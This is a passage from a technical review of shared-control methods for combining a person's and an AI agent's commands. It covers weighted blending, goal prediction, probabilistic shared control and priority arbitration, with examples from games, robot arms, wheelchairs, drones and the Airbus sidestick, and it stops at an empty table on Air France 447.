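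In the first simultaneous mode, the game averages the players' inputs into one direction, and opposite inputs can stop the sphere. One player can finish the game while the others do nothing. In the second mode, speed rises with the number of players pushing, so a lone player moves the sphere at a quarter of full speed, and it reaches full speed only when all four push the same way. In effect, this mode counts idle players as zeros, as a plain mean of four inputs would. Mascetti and colleagues treat the two modes as one when they describe Shairit as an averaging game with a speed limit that depends on how many players push.

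The developers tested the four modes on 24 groups, each of which played one mode, and analysed the answers of 94 people. Enjoyment was high in every mode. Neither enjoyment nor the players' sense of competence or autonomy differed significantly between modes. Players in the averaging mode felt less like a team than those in an alternating mode where the others could vote to extend a player's turn. The developers attribute this to averaging, which let people win without cooperating. These comparisons are weak evidence that the modes are equally good, since each simultaneous mode had only 19 players in the analysis and experience with games varied between groups. The test also had no group of people playing alone.

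In both games, players handed over control informally by letting go. Four people who tried WeGame for longer sessions released their controllers when they thought they were spoiling a precise jump, then rejoined. In Shairit's averaging mode, experienced players felt more competent than novices, and the developers suggest that they may have taken over while the others stopped steering. Letting go hands over full control only if the system leaves idle inputs out of the average. A plain mean of two inputs halves the agent's input when the pilot releases the stick, so the car turns too little just when the agent is meant to be in charge.

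### From human partners to software

Studies of human pairs can show how a person copes when averaging halves the effect of their control stick, because that depends on the averaging rule and the person. They are a much less reliable guide to how well a person and an AI agent will perform together, because that depends on whether the partner adapts.

*Let's Move It Together* (Wahn, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2018), a review of experiments in which two people controlled one object, found that pairs tended to beat individuals when both partners could make every movement, partly because they could divide the work as they went along. In one experiment, partners who had to speed an object up and then stop it on a target fell into roles, with one accelerating and the other braking. When people did the same task with a recording of human movements, neither the roles nor the benefit appeared, even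 though they believed their partner was real.

Software can also be a responsive partner. Wahn and colleagues describe a tracking task in which people practised with a simulated partner that was modelled on a human one and reacted to them. This improved their later solo performance about as much as practising with a person did. So the recording probably failed more because it could not respond than because it was not human. The GamePals agent falls between the recording and the simulated partner. It reacts to where the car goes, and so to the results of the pilot's steering, but not to the pilot's commands themselves. It also could not learn to leave part of the steering to the pilot.

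The skill gap may also be much larger when one partner is software. Wahn and colleagues report that partners with similar abilities gained most from working together, but in tasks that gave each partner a separate direction of movement. The variance condition predicts something similar for averaging. A superhuman agent and a beginner probably exceed the threefold limit by a wide margin, in which case an equal average gives the beginner's input more weight than accuracy alone would justify.

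## Weighting the agent by its confidence

Weighted blending gives the two actors unequal shares. If w is the agent's weight, between 0 and 1, the machine executes

u = (1 - w)h + wa

Equal averaging is the case w = 0.5. When both actors aim for the same value and make independent errors, the most accurate mix weights each actor by the inverse of its error variance. The agent's weight is then

w = σ_h²/(σ_h² + σ_a²)

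where σ_h² is the person's error variance and σ_a² is the agent's. With typical errors of 0.25 for the pilot and 0.10 for the agent, a case where equal averaging does worse than the agent alone, the formula sets w to 0.86. The typical error then falls to 0.093, slightly better than the agent's own.

That weight is appropriate only while the person and the agent have the same goal. If the Rocket League pilot steers fully left for the boost pad and the agent steers fully right for the ball, a weight of 0.86 on the agent steers the car right at 0.72 of full lock. Designers therefore usually make w depend on an estimate of whether the agent is pursuing the person's goal.

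An agent's confidence in its own play, such as the confidence levels in GamePals, is a poor substitute for that estimate as a weight. A bot that plays to win may be almost certain that turning right is the best move while having no information about what the pilot wants.

### From an arm movement to a command

Much of the work on this problem comes from teleoperation, where a person steers a robot arm towards one of a few objects. Weighted blending dates back to at least 2005, when one system increased its assistance with the probability of the predicted intent, up to a cap. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) gave the method its best-known form in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*. They treated many existing methods as one formula with different rules for the weight, and studied which rules worked for users.

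Their robot, HERB, has two arms. A camera system tracks the user's arm, and the arm's pose serves as the command h. If a bottle and a box stand on a table and the user wants the box, the system has to infer that goal, compute a command towards it and blend that command with the user's.

The simplest way to infer the goal is to pick the object closest to the user's hand. In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), the confidence in that prediction is

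c = max(0, 1 - d/D)

where d is the distance from the user's arm pose to the predicted target and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. Suppose that D is 50 cm and that the hand is 28 cm from the bottle and 30 cm from the box. The system predicts the bottle, wrongly, with a confidence of 0.44.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) instead uses the whole history of the user's inputs. Its method, maximum entropy inverse optimal control, assumes that people tend to move efficiently but not perfectly, so a movement becomes exponentially less likely the more effort it wastes. Suppose the hand started 40 cm from the bottle and 48 cm from the box, and has moved 20 cm to a point 28 cm from the bottle and 30 cm from the box. Someone heading for the bottle would have wasted 20 + 28 - 40 = 8 cm, and someone heading for the box only 20 + 30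 - 48 = 2 cm. If the likelihood falls by a factor of e for every 4 cm wasted, the box is about 4.5 times as likely as the bottle, or 82% against 18%.

Once the system has picked a goal, it computes the agent's command, typically the next step along a short path to the object. If the system has picked the bottle, the agent's command might be 5 cm per second to the left, while the user steers towards the box at 5 cm per second to the right. At w = 0.44, the robot's hand moves right at only 0.6 cm per second.

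The agent's weight, w, also limits which outputs the user can produce. On a stick axis from -1 to 1, the user controls a band of outputs 2(1 - w) wide, so a weight of 0.8 leaves the user a fifth of the full range. Above w = 0.5, the user can no longer cancel a full command from the agent. A designer can preserve that ability by capping the weight at 0.5.

A system that infers the user's goal from a list can assign high confidence to the wrong goal when the list is incomplete. If the list contains only a bottle and a box, their probabilities add up to 100% even when the user is reaching for a cup, so one of them may get a high probability. A safer system also checks whether any goal on the list explains the movement well, and leaves the user in control if none does.

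### The cautious and aggressive settings

Dragan and Srinivasa compared two rules for turning confidence into a weight. Their timid rule raises w with confidence but caps it below 1, so the user always keeps some control. Their aggressive rule gives the robot full control once its confidence passes a threshold. In the example with the bottle and the box, an aggressive robot with a threshold of 0.4 would move left at full speed.

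The user can still correct this mistake because the system measures distance from the user's arm, not the robot's. If the user keeps reaching for the box, their arm eventually gets closer to it and the prediction changes. If the system measured distance from the robot's hand, then as the robot approached the bottle, the system would grow more confident that the user wanted it.

Eight students used both settings on four kinds of task, always reaching for the farther of two objects. The target was either easy to reach or at the limit of the user's range. In half the tasks, the researchers told the robot the correct goal. In the other half, the robot predicted that the user wanted the closest object, so it started out wrong.

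| Target | Robot's prediction | Faster setting | Setting users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Right | About equal | Evenly split |
| Hard | Right | Aggressive | Aggressive |
| Easy | Wrong | Cautious | Cautious |
| Hard | Wrong | Cautious | Cautious |

Tasks took 19.4 seconds longer overall on the aggressive setting, but only because the robot was designed to be wrong half the time. *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013), a fuller account of the study, reports that the aggressive setting would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. This implies that one wrong prediction adds about as much time as five right ones save. The 16% figure is rough, because only eight people took part and each did every combination once. It also depends on how quickly a user can correct the robot.

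The results also help explain why one earlier study found aggressive assistance better while another found that users preferred manual control. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the difference to how hard the tasks were. They conclude that the weight should depend on confidence in the prediction, the difficulty of the task and the individual user. On easy tasks with a correct prediction, some users chose the cautious setting even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

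After seeing the robot make a mistake, users distrusted the aggressive setting and could not tell from the robot's motion whether it was right this time. Later systems try to show the robot's intention directly. Among the recent methods Hagenow and colleagues review, some indicate the planned assistance through forces on the control device, and one displays it in augmented reality with the uncertainty about the user's goal.

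### People adapt to the predictor

Users can also make their goals easier to predict. Dragan and colleagues trained four people by showing them which goal the robot was predicting and with what probability. The people learned to exaggerate, swinging the arm wide to the left or right of the direct path. On a scale from -1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right), the average prediction score rose only from 0.19 to 0.27. The robot, HERB, has different joints and proportions from a person, which made the exaggerated movements hard to produce. With four new people and a simulated robot whose arm matched a human one, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.42.

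A user who exaggerates their input here sends the agent a clearer signal, and the agent then pulls the same way, whereas a pilot under equal averaging exaggerates to move the average. But a predictor that assumes efficient movement can misread a user who is pushing back against unwanted help. Aronson and Short (2024) found that people consciously change how they steer when the assistance changes. In one of their studies, members of the public used a robot to pick up a cup and succeeded even though the assistance directed them towards wrong goals. This is good for safety, but it means that success alone doesn't show that the assistance helped.

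### Two safe paths and an unsafe mean

Even a perfect prediction of the goal can leave the route open. Suppose that an obstacle lies straight ahead, the person steers left of it at -0.6 and the agent steers right of it at 0.6. Any steering value between -0.4 and 0.4 leads to a collision. The blend is

u = -0.6 + 1.2w

which hits the obstacle for every weight between about 0.17 and 0.83. Below that range the agent contributes little, and above it the agent overrides a choice that was already safe. A weight that rises smoothly with confidence may pass through the dangerous range on its way up.

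Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, turned this objection into a mathematical argument. Trautman scores each combination of paths by multiplying three quantities: the probability that the person intends a given path, the agent's rating of its own path for safety and efficiency, and the agreement between the two. In the simplest version, agreement falls off as

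exp(-(h - a)²/2γ)

where γ sets how much disagreement the system tolerates.

If the system takes the person's input literally and the agent's ratings form a single bell curve, the best path is exactly a weighted blend. The agent's weight is γ/(γ + σ_a²), where γ is the tolerance for disagreement and σ_a² is the variance of the agent's curve. This is the accuracy formula from the start of the section, with γ in place of the person's error variance.

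If either curve has more than one peak, the best path is generally not a blend. When an agent sees two safe ways round an obstacle, its curve has a peak on each side of the obstacle and a valley in the middle. Linear blending averages only the highest peak with the person's input, so the result can land in the valley. Trautman shows that this conclusion holds for any definition of agreement.

The proof shows that blending can miss the best path, but the paper contains no experiments and doesn't establish how often blending causes a crash. Trautman concedes that the blend is still optimal if the person's most likely path and the agent's best path are close together. "Optimal" also means optimal according to the system's own models, so a model that misses an obstacle can rate an unsafe path highly under either method.

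Trautman also objects that goal-based blending uses the person's movement twice, first to predict the goal the agent pursues and then as a command in the blend. If an unsteady hand slips to the left, the slip moves the robot left and can also pull the prediction towards the left-hand object. Adjusting the weight could in principle compensate, but Trautman sees no statistically sound way to calculate the adjustment. The objection applies directly to Dragan and Srinivasa's method, although that method evidently helped users when its prediction was right.

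### Ways round the obstacle

Trautman's remedy, probabilistic shared control, keeps several safe paths as candidates and uses the person's input to choose among them. Suppose the agent has a right-hand path with a steering value of 0.6 and a score of 0.6, and a left-hand path with a steering value of -0.5 and a score of 0.4. The person steers at -0.6, and γ is 0.2. The agreement term is about 0.98 for the left path and 0.03 for the right one. Multiplying by the scores gives 0.39 for the left path and 0.02 for the right, so the robot goes left, even though the agent alone would have gone right.

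*Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) distinguishes between combining inputs in parallel and in series. It uses "policy blending" for parallel systems, which combine separate commands from the person and the agent. In a series system, which it calls "policy shaping", the person's input influences the agent's command, and the robot executes only that command. Shaping avoids the unsafe mean if the agent produces only safe commands. However, the person always acts through the agent, so an agent that has failed to find the person's preferred path can prevent them from taking it.

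Another remedy is to settle the plan before blending the commands. Once the person and the agent are both going left, averaging their steering is much less likely to cause a collision. The system has to choose one goal rather than average them, because the point midway between a bottle and a box may be bare table.

The system can also leave the choice to the person. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement*, used reinforcement learning to train a system to give the person more weight at decision points, such as two routes round an obstacle or two candidate objects, and the robot more weight elsewhere. The system outperformed direct control in reaching and grasping tasks, but the tests used simulated controllers instead of people, and these may not hesitate or change their minds as real users do.

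Almost any of these methods can include a safety check. The system computes the blend, tests whether it leads to a collision and, if so, replaces it with the nearest safe command. In the example with the obstacle, an equal blend gives 0, and the nearest safe values are -0.4 and 0.4. The check prevents the crash but doesn't favour either side, and small changes in the inputs could make the robot switch between them. Breaking ties in the person's favour would fix this.

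### Testing the alternatives on a wheelchair

Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, tested linear blending against probabilistic shared control. Participants sat in a stationary wheelchair and drove a simulated one along a narrow corridor, through an open space and out through a narrow doorway. They used a joystick, a head array (switches worked by moving the head) or a sip-and-puff switch (worked by breathing into a tube). With each device they drove once without help and once with each kind of assistance.

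The researchers recruited 13 able-bodied people and analysed data from the ten who managed to finish using the sip-and-puff switch. The table gives the average number of collisions, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Device | No assistance | Linear blending | Probabilistic shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-and-puff switch | 29.0 ± 22.5 | 9.4 ± 14.1 | 5.4 ± 3.5 |
| Head array | 8.6 ± 8.1 | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 2.2 ± 1.3 |

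Linear blending and probabilistic control both significantly reduced collisions with the head array and the sip-and-puff switch, but neither significantly improved driving with the joystick. Ezeh and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly overall. Collisions varied widely between drivers who used linear blending with the sip-and-puff switch, which suggests that a few people still crashed often. The average over ten drivers doesn't show this clearly. Participants preferred linear blending with the head array. With the sip-and-puff switch, they rated probabilistic control as more useful than no assistance. Their rating of linear blending fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

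The study is a weak test of the obstacle argument because its version of linear blending already avoided much of the problem. The planner's weight depended on distance from obstacles instead of confidence in a goal. This weight became very high near obstacles, so the dangerous middle weights would have been less common there. The planner also aimed for a point one metre ahead in the direction the driver had indicated, which made it less likely to choose the opposite side from the driver.

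The probabilistic version was also simpler than Trautman's theory. It modelled the driver's intention as a bell curve around the current input, and it treated joystick input as exact. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a framework for shared navigation, identifies this single-peaked model of intent as a common limitation of probabilistic methods. The planner's map was also too coarse for the tightest gaps, so a method that should have executed only safe commands still caused collisions.

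A related experiment, *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017), found that probabilistic control was safer than linear blending, particularly for novices. Together, the two studies suggest that the probabilistic method helps most when the driver's input is unreliable, though neither shows that it is better for every device or driver.

### A separate weight for each dimension

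A single weight can also be too coarse, because it applies to both the position and the rotation of a robot hand, and people often adjust one before the other. If the agent's weight rises as the hand approaches the object, the agent takes over the rotation as well, just when the person is about to start adjusting it.

Bowman and Zhang (2023), in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, give each of the six dimensions of movement its own weight. For each dimension, they calculate one weight from the robot's progress towards the goal and another from the progress of the person's hand. The final weight lies between them:

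w_i = H_i + B_i(R_i - H_i)

Here R_i is the weight based on the robot's progress, H_i is the weight based on the person's progress, and B_i is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the person's willingness to accept help. If R_i is 0.9, H_i is 0.3 and B_i is 0.25, the agent gets a weight of 0.45 in that dimension. The system estimates B_i by comparing how the person and the robot are changing speed, using a formula adapted from a psychological theory of how people pace themselves towards a goal.

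Ten volunteers used hand movements in front of a depth camera to make a robot pick kitchen utensils out of a holder and drop them in a bin. The researchers gave the robot the goals but added position errors and a time delay. Each volunteer did nine runs with the separate weights and nine with a standard single weight, for 90 runs per method.

The separate weights raised the success rate, but not significantly (p = 0.092). They significantly reduced the time taken (p = 0.014). The robot's movements also matched the person's commands more closely on both of Bowman and Zhang's measures (p < 0.001), although this is partly to be expected, because the method can reduce the robot's weight where the two disagree. The p-values are somewhat too low if the tests treat repeated attempts by the same ten people as independent.

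Ten participants is normal for a study in this field. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 had fewer than two participants, and the median among studies with more than two was ten. They also found no common benchmark, so it is hard to compare rules developed on different robots and tasks.

Bowman and Zhang expect a single weight to remain adequate when the controls have only two or three dimensions, when there is little uncertainty, or when the task involves little rotation. A car with steering and a combined pedal axis has only two control dimensions, but a designer using GamePals could still give the agent a high weight for braking and a low one for steering.

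### Doing without an explicit weight

*Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) argues that choosing the weight is usually the hard part of blending, because the right value depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and the uncertainty in the robot's own plan. Its method has no separate weight. The robot follows a learned pattern of movement that leads it to the goal from wherever it is. The person's command pushes it to a new position, and it continues from there.

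Javdani and colleagues model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the system must act without knowing some part of the situation, here the person's goal. For each possible action, the system estimates the remaining cost of reaching each object, multiplies it by the probability that the object is the goal, and adds the results. It then chooses the action with the lowest total.

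Javdani and colleagues' method can help even when the system is unsure which object the person wants. If a bottle and a box stand side by side at the back of a cupboard and each has a 50% probability of being the target, a rule based on confidence may provide no help. Their method can start moving the hand into the cupboard straight away, because that brings it closer to both objects, and leave the choice between left and right for later.

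The exact calculation is intractable, so the method uses an approximation called hindsight optimization, which assumes that the system will learn the true goal after the next action. As a result, the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants. The method also needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people move towards them. In a user study, it let people finish tasks faster and with less input than a system that predicted a goal and then blended its commands with the person's. But users disagreed about which system they preferred, because some valued control more than speed.

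Diffusion models remove the need for a list of goals. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, train one on demonstrations of skilled control. During use, the system adds random noise to the person's command, and the model removes it in small steps, moving the command towards what a skilled operator might do in the same situation. If the demonstrations include routes to the left and right of an obstacle but none through it, a person who steers left should usually end up on the left-hand route. The amount of noise still acts much like a weight, since adding more increases the model's influence, from barely changing the person's command to replacing it.

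Explicit weights are still in use. *BlenDAgger* (2026) uses the standard blending formula to correct robots while they learn. When a person intervenes, the robot executes a blend of the person's action and its own, and the system uses the result as training data. It needs no list of goals because the person corrects the movement directly. But if the weight is 0.5 and the robot's action is wrong, the training example is only halfway to the person's correction, so the person may have to exaggerate or correct the same mistake again. Setting the robot's weight to zero during interventions avoids this and makes the method the same as HG-DAgger, an earlier system that gives the person full control.

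## Giving one actor priority

Priority arbitration executes only one actor's command, so it avoids compromises that neither actor wanted, such as driving straight on between the boost pad and the ball. But the designer has to decide in advance whose command takes priority and when.

Under human priority, the agent has control until the person does something. If h is the person's command, a is the agent's and d is a threshold, the machine executes

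u = h if |h| > d, otherwise a

Under agent priority, the person has control until the agent objects:

u = h if the agent judges h acceptable, otherwise a

*Behavior Circuits, a Framework to combine Human and Machine Commands* (Baumgärtner, Dieterich and colleagues) uses the robotics terms "deliberative shared control" for rules that let the person override the machine and "safeguarded navigation" for rules that let the machine step in to prevent a collision, for instance.

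Cimolino and Graham class 13 systems as selecting one command. The software supervises the person in seven of them, the person supervises the software in five, and neither supervises the other in one. The software can overrule the person in all three wheelchairs and both remotely controlled robots in this group, while the person makes the final decision in both creativity tools.

### The case for each

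The person's main advantage is knowing the goal. Under human priority, a pilot who pushes fully left towards the boost pad gets a full left turn, whatever the agent is doing, and the agent drives whenever the pilot gives no input. The system doesn't have to predict anyone's intention, and the pilot can learn the rule quickly.

Giving the person priority fails when their command is dangerous. A wheelchair user who knocks the joystick at the top of a staircase overrules the software when its correction is most needed. Cimolino and Graham describe a similar case, in which a user mistakenly steers into traffic and the software turns the chair along the pavement instead. The software only has to detect that the road is dangerous, not work out where the user is going. Away from hazards, the user keeps the joystick's full range, whereas averaging the two inputs equally would halve it everywhere.

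An agent with priority must judge commands very reliably, because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that one command in 200 is dangerous, and that the agent catches 95% of the dangerous commands and wrongly rejects 2% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 commands, 50 are dangerous. The agent stops about 48 of these and rejects 199 safe ones, so four out of five interventions are mistakes. This may be a good trade-off beside a staircase, but it is a poor one in Rocket League, where "acceptable" would have to mean good play. A superhuman agent could reject most of a beginner's commands and leave the beginner with almost no control.

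Sentouh and colleagues' lane-keeping system enforces limits on stability and lane position. A car can measure both, which makes the system's judgement easier than a game agent's. But these limits are only a proxy for safety. If a driver swerved out of the lane to avoid a fallen cyclist, a system of this kind that had not detected the cyclist could steer the car back.

In Gekku Aim, a shooting game, the agent has priority only at the moment the player fires. The player aims freely until then, when the agent replaces that aim with the exact direction of the closest opponent. A player who can't hold a steady aim therefore still decides when to shoot, and sees the aim respond normally before firing. The drawback is that the agent chooses the target, so if the player was aiming at someone farther away, the shot goes to the wrong opponent. A designer could limit the agent's correction to a few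 degrees, which would keep the player's choice of target in most cases.

### When doing nothing is a choice

The formula for human priority treats a small command as no command, so an unpressed button leaves the decision to the agent. If the pilot presses jump, the car jumps; otherwise, the agent decides whether to jump. This is the same as disjunctive triggering, so even with human priority, the pilot can't veto the agent's jumps.

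Mascetti and colleagues suggest a variant, which they did not test, where the pilot wins only if the two commands conflict:

if h and a conflict, u = h; otherwise, u = the usual merge of h and a

For a button, the effect of giving the pilot priority depends on whether pressing and not pressing count as a conflict. If they do, the agent has no effect, because the pilot's command overrides the agent's when they disagree and the merge changes nothing when they agree. If they don't, two button commands never conflict, and the usual merge always applies. In GamePals, that merge is disjunctive triggering.

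The variant is more useful on a stick, where left and right are clear opposites. The system could average the two commands when they point the same way and obey the pilot when they don't. A pilot who steers fully left while the agent steers fully right would then turn fully left instead of driving straight. The agent could still strengthen or soften a turn that both want. However, the steering can change abruptly when the pilot crosses the middle of the stick. If the agent is at 0.8 and the pilot moves from 0.01 to -0.01, the car's steering changes from 0.405 to -0.01.

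A more direct solution is to give the person a way to request no action. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the game Lunar Lander, in which the player lands a spacecraft with a main engine and side thrusters. When the player pressed no key, the agent chose the action alone. An extra key let the player request no thrust, and the system treated that request like any other command.

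### Where to put the threshold

A stick never rests at exactly zero, so giving the person priority requires a dead zone, a range of small inputs that the system ignores. The table shows the effect of a dead zone of 0.2 when the agent is steering left at -0.8.

| Pilot's input | What the pilot wants | What the car executes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A hard right turn | 0.9 |
| 0.15 | A gentle right turn | -0.8 |
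| 0 | To go straight | -0.8 |
| 0.3, from a tremor | Nothing in particular | 0.3 |

The system ignores a weak but deliberate input of 0.15 for a gentle turn, while a tremor of 0.3 locks the agent out. Moving the threshold can't fix both errors, because lowering it to 0.1 to accept the gentle turn also accepts the tremor, and raising it to 0.35 to block the tremor also blocks every gentle turn. A pilot who can move the stick only to 0.15 would never gain control, so the designer at least has to set the threshold relative to each pilot's range of movement.

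Averaging the input over time separates a tremor from a steady push better than checking its size does. Suppose the tremor swings evenly between -0.3 and 0.3 five times a second. Its average over any fifth of a second is zero, while a steady push of 0.15 keeps an average of 0.15. A threshold of 0.1 on this average would separate them. Averaging delays the response, because a new push of 0.15 takes about 0.13 seconds to raise the average above 0.1. Real tremors are less regular, so some of the movement would get through.

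### Jumps and rapid switching

Unlike averaging, priority can turn a tiny movement of the stick into a large change of direction. If the agent's input is -0.8 and the pilot moves from 0.19 to 0.21, crossing the threshold, the steering jumps from -0.8 to 0.21, about half of its full range. The jump is as large as the difference between the two inputs. Baumgärtner and colleagues note that such jerks are unpleasant and also make drivers perform worse, because they try to compensate for them.

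If the stick hovers near the threshold, the jumps can repeat many times a second. The tremor in the example exceeds the threshold twice in each cycle, once on each side, so the pilot would take control from the agent ten times a second and hold it slightly over half the time.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, setting a higher threshold for taking control than for giving it back. If the pilot takes control at 0.25 and loses it at 0.15, a small wobble around 0.2 no longer causes a switch. A large tremor still causes rapid switching because it passes through zero on every swing. A waiting period prevents this, and George and colleagues used one of just over a second in their driving simulator. But a constant tremor never stays below the threshold for that long, so the agent would never regain control.

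Fading spreads the switch over time. If control moves from the agent to the pilot over a quarter of a second, the steering changes smoothly from one command to the other. The system blends the two commands during that time, so the car can briefly steer towards an obstacle that both actors wanted to avoid. At 15 metres per second, the car also travels almost four metres before the pilot has full control. A designer can limit the danger by letting the pilot take over at once and fading only when control returns to the agent.

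Baumgärtner and colleagues smooth the switch without a timer. They extend the logical OR of two buttons to values between -1 and 1:

OR(x, y) = x + y - xy · tanh(x + y)/tanh(2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth curve that changes sign at zero, so the formula treats left and right alike. Applying OR twice gives a rule they call PREVAIL:

PREVAIL(h, a) = OR(h, OR(h, a))

When the person's command is 0, the output is the agent's command, and when the person pushes fully right against the agent's full left turn, the output is fully right. A partial push doesn't always give the person priority. If the person pushes halfway right against a full left turn, the robot still turns left at about 0.33, and the person has to push to about 0.6 to make it go straight. The person also can't overrule the agent by centring the stick, a weakness that Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge.

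The same rule can give priority to software. In another of their designs, a steering assistant helps the person drive a small robot to a target, and a collision-avoidance system overrides both when it has to turn the robot. This combines the two forms of priority sensibly, because the software overrides the person only to avoid collisions.

A takeover button removes the need for a threshold. The pilot presses it to claim control, and from then on any steering input counts as a command, even 0.15 or 0. Like a cancel button, though, it is one more control to operate, and a pilot who struggles to press buttons quickly may be unable to use it in an emergency.

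### Choosing the closest acceptable action

An agent that rejects a person's command can execute the acceptable action closest to that command, rather than the action it rates highest. Reddy and colleagues built an agent that does this.

The agent learns by trial and error to estimate the long-run value, Q, of each action. An action x is acceptable if

Q(x) - Q_min ≥ (1 - α)(Q_max - Q_min)

where Q_max and Q_min are the values of the best and worst actions available. The tolerance, α, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the agent accepts only the best action, and at 1 it accepts anything, so the person has full control.

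Lunar Lander has six actions, because the player can steer left, right or not at all, with the main engine on or off. Suppose the lander is falling too fast and the actions have the following values, measured relative to the worst action.

| | Left | No steering | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine on | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Engine off | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The player steers right with the engine off, which is the worst choice. With α at 0.6, an action needs a value of at least 4, so the agent accepts only the three actions with the engine on. It picks the one closest to the player's command, so it keeps steering right but turns the engine on. With α at 0, the agent would have steered left.

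Staying close to the person's command matters because people steer by watching the effects of their actions. Reddy and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps ignoring the player also makes the player's input worse, and the agent needs that input. In their version of the game, only the player could see the landing site. The agent received the player's key presses and the lander's position and speed, and had to learn to infer from the key presses where the site was.

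Because acceptability is measured against the worst action, the agent is more tolerant of mediocre commands when a disastrous one is available. Suppose the best action is worth -5, a mediocre one -40 and the worst -105. With α at 0.6, the agent accepts the mediocre action. If the worst action were worth -45 instead, the agent would reject the mediocre action, even though its value and that of the best action had not changed.

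Reddy and colleagues first tested the method with simulated pilots. One was slow to change its action, one sometimes chose an action at random, and one only steered towards the landing site and never used the main engine.

| Simulated pilot | Successful landings, alone | With agent | Crashes, alone | With agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Erratic | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
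| Only shows direction | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

Without input from a pilot, the agent landed successfully in only 3% of attempts and crashed in 16%. A tolerance of about 0.5 worked best for the slow and erratic pilots, whose commands were often good. A tolerance of 0 worked best for the pilot that only showed the direction, because its commands were useful as information but not as actions.

After 20 practice attempts, twelve people each attempted 30 landings alone and 30 with the agent. Reddy and colleagues set α to 0.6 and strengthened the lander's legs because the normal game was too hard for people. Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help. The teams both succeeded and crashed significantly more often than the agent alone. An agent that isn't given the landing site can avoid many crashes by staying in the air, so its low crash rate is a poor measure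 of how well it would do the whole task. Participants found the help most useful for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent. They also thought it stabilized the lander too much, which slowed the descent.

In a second study, four people flew a real quadrotor drone. They had 30 seconds to land it on a pad with its camera facing a chosen object, such as a red chair. The agent was given the pad's location but not the object the camera had to face. This time the person had priority over the agent. Pressing any key gave the person full control, and the agent flew when no key was pressed.

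People rarely reached the pad when flying alone but reached it consistently with the agent. They typically turned the drone towards the object first, then let go of the keys and left the landing to the agent. This is close to an ideal case for human priority, because the person's knowledge and the agent's skill were useful at different times, and keys need no dead zone. As in Lunar Lander, the teams crashed more often than the agent alone. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence from four people mainly anecdotal. Both studies show that this kind of help is better than none, but neither compared priority with averaging or blending.

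### Takeovers as a game

Designers usually choose switching thresholds by hand. In *Flip Co-op*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) instead derive them from a game in which the person and the agent each decide, at every step, whether to request a switch or do nothing. In the basic version, both try to minimize the same sum of penalties for driving errors, control effort and each request. The penalty for a request can represent, for example, the effort of turning one's attention back to the road.

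The person has more authority than the agent. While the person is driving, the agent gets control only if both request the switch. While the agent is driving, the person takes over with probability p if only the person requests the switch, and with certainty if both do.

Let G be the future cost saved if the person drives instead of the agent, and let c_h be the cost of the person's attempt. Trying alone is better than doing nothing if pG is greater than c_h, or

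G > c_h/p

If c_h is 0.35, the saving has to exceed 0.5 when attempts succeed 70% of the time, and 0.875 when they succeed only 40% of the time. An unreliable takeover button therefore causes some attempts to fail and makes others no longer worth making.

*Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) applies a later version to a simulated car keeping to the centre of its lane at 15 metres per second. The table gives an upper bound on the total cost for any starting position of a given size.

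| Who drives | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Agent throughout | 270.19 |
| Person throughout | 222.54 |
| Switching at fixed intervals | 230.20 |
| Calculated switching, agent starts | 219.79 |

The reported improvement of 18.65% is relative to the agent driving throughout. Calculated switching is only about 1% better than leaving the person in control. The "person" was a fixed steering formula, and no human took part in either study.

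The switching rule in the 2026 paper also has a gap. A takeover that both actors request always succeeds and incurs a total charge of c_h + c_a, where c_a is the charge for the agent's request, so it is worthwhile only if G is greater than that sum. The proof omits this comparison, and the rule can approve the switch when G is greater than only c_a/(1 - p). With c_h at 0.35, c_a at 0.2 and p at 0.4, the rule would approve a switch that saves 0.4 but incurs a charge of 0.55.

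Assuming that both actors have the same cost also leaves out most of the conflict between a pilot who wants boost fuel and an agent that wants the ball. *Flip Co-op* includes an extension in which the two actors have different costs, but when the person is driving, it works only if both put the same value on the agent taking over. The pilot and the agent in Rocket League would probably not meet that condition, since each would expect to do better by driving.

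### Two pilots and a takeover button

Airbus cockpits normally add the two pilots' sidestick inputs, but either pilot can press a button to take priority. According to *AF 447 report out*, a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, the last pilot to press and hold the button has priority, and the aircraft ignores the other stick. A red arrow lights up in front of the pilot who has lost priority.

The button makes it clear at any moment which pilot's input counts, however gently that pilot moves the stick. It doesn't settle a dispute, because the other pilot can take priority by pressing next.

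This happened on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation, reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders. The captain was resting when the trouble began, and two other pilots were at the controls.

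| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
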